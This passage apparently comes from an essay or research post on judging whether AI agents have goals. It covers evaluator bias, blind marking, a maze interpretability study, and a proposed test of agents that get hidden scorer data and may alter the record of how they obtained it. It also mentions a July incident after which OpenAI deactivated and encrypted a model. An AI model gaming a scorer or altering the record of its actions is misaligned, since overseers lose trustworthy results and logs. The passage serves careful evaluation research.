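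The impression that a real system has goals is probably slightly better evidence than this, because people also respond to flexible behaviour, which is a reasonable sign of a goal. But much of the impression a language model gives comes from its language, which training on human writing would produce whether or not the model had goals.

The tendency to attribute aims can still affect a test through the people who design and mark it, as it did when researchers treated an odd chess move as a trick. Researchers can guard against this by deciding beforehand what will count as a pass, reporting every run and not just the striking ones, and having people mark the results without knowing which instructions the model received. Studies of a model's internal values need similar care. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* argues that they also have trouble deciding what counts as a goal.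 Mini and colleagues addressed this well in their maze study by changing the values that tracked the cheese, which made the mouse go somewhere else.

Researchers could test the agents' motives in a similar way by changing what the agents know about the scorer. They would give agents impossible tasks and the hidden data in a properly sealed environment. They would tell one group that the scorer checks only the data, and another that it also checks the record of how they got it. If the first group handed in the data at once and the second looked for ways to alter the record, it would be fair to say that both were trying to pass. If both groups kept exploring, "wants a high score" would be the wrong description, and something more like habit or curiosity would fit better. METR could not run a test like this on the main model in the July attack because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it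 after the incident.
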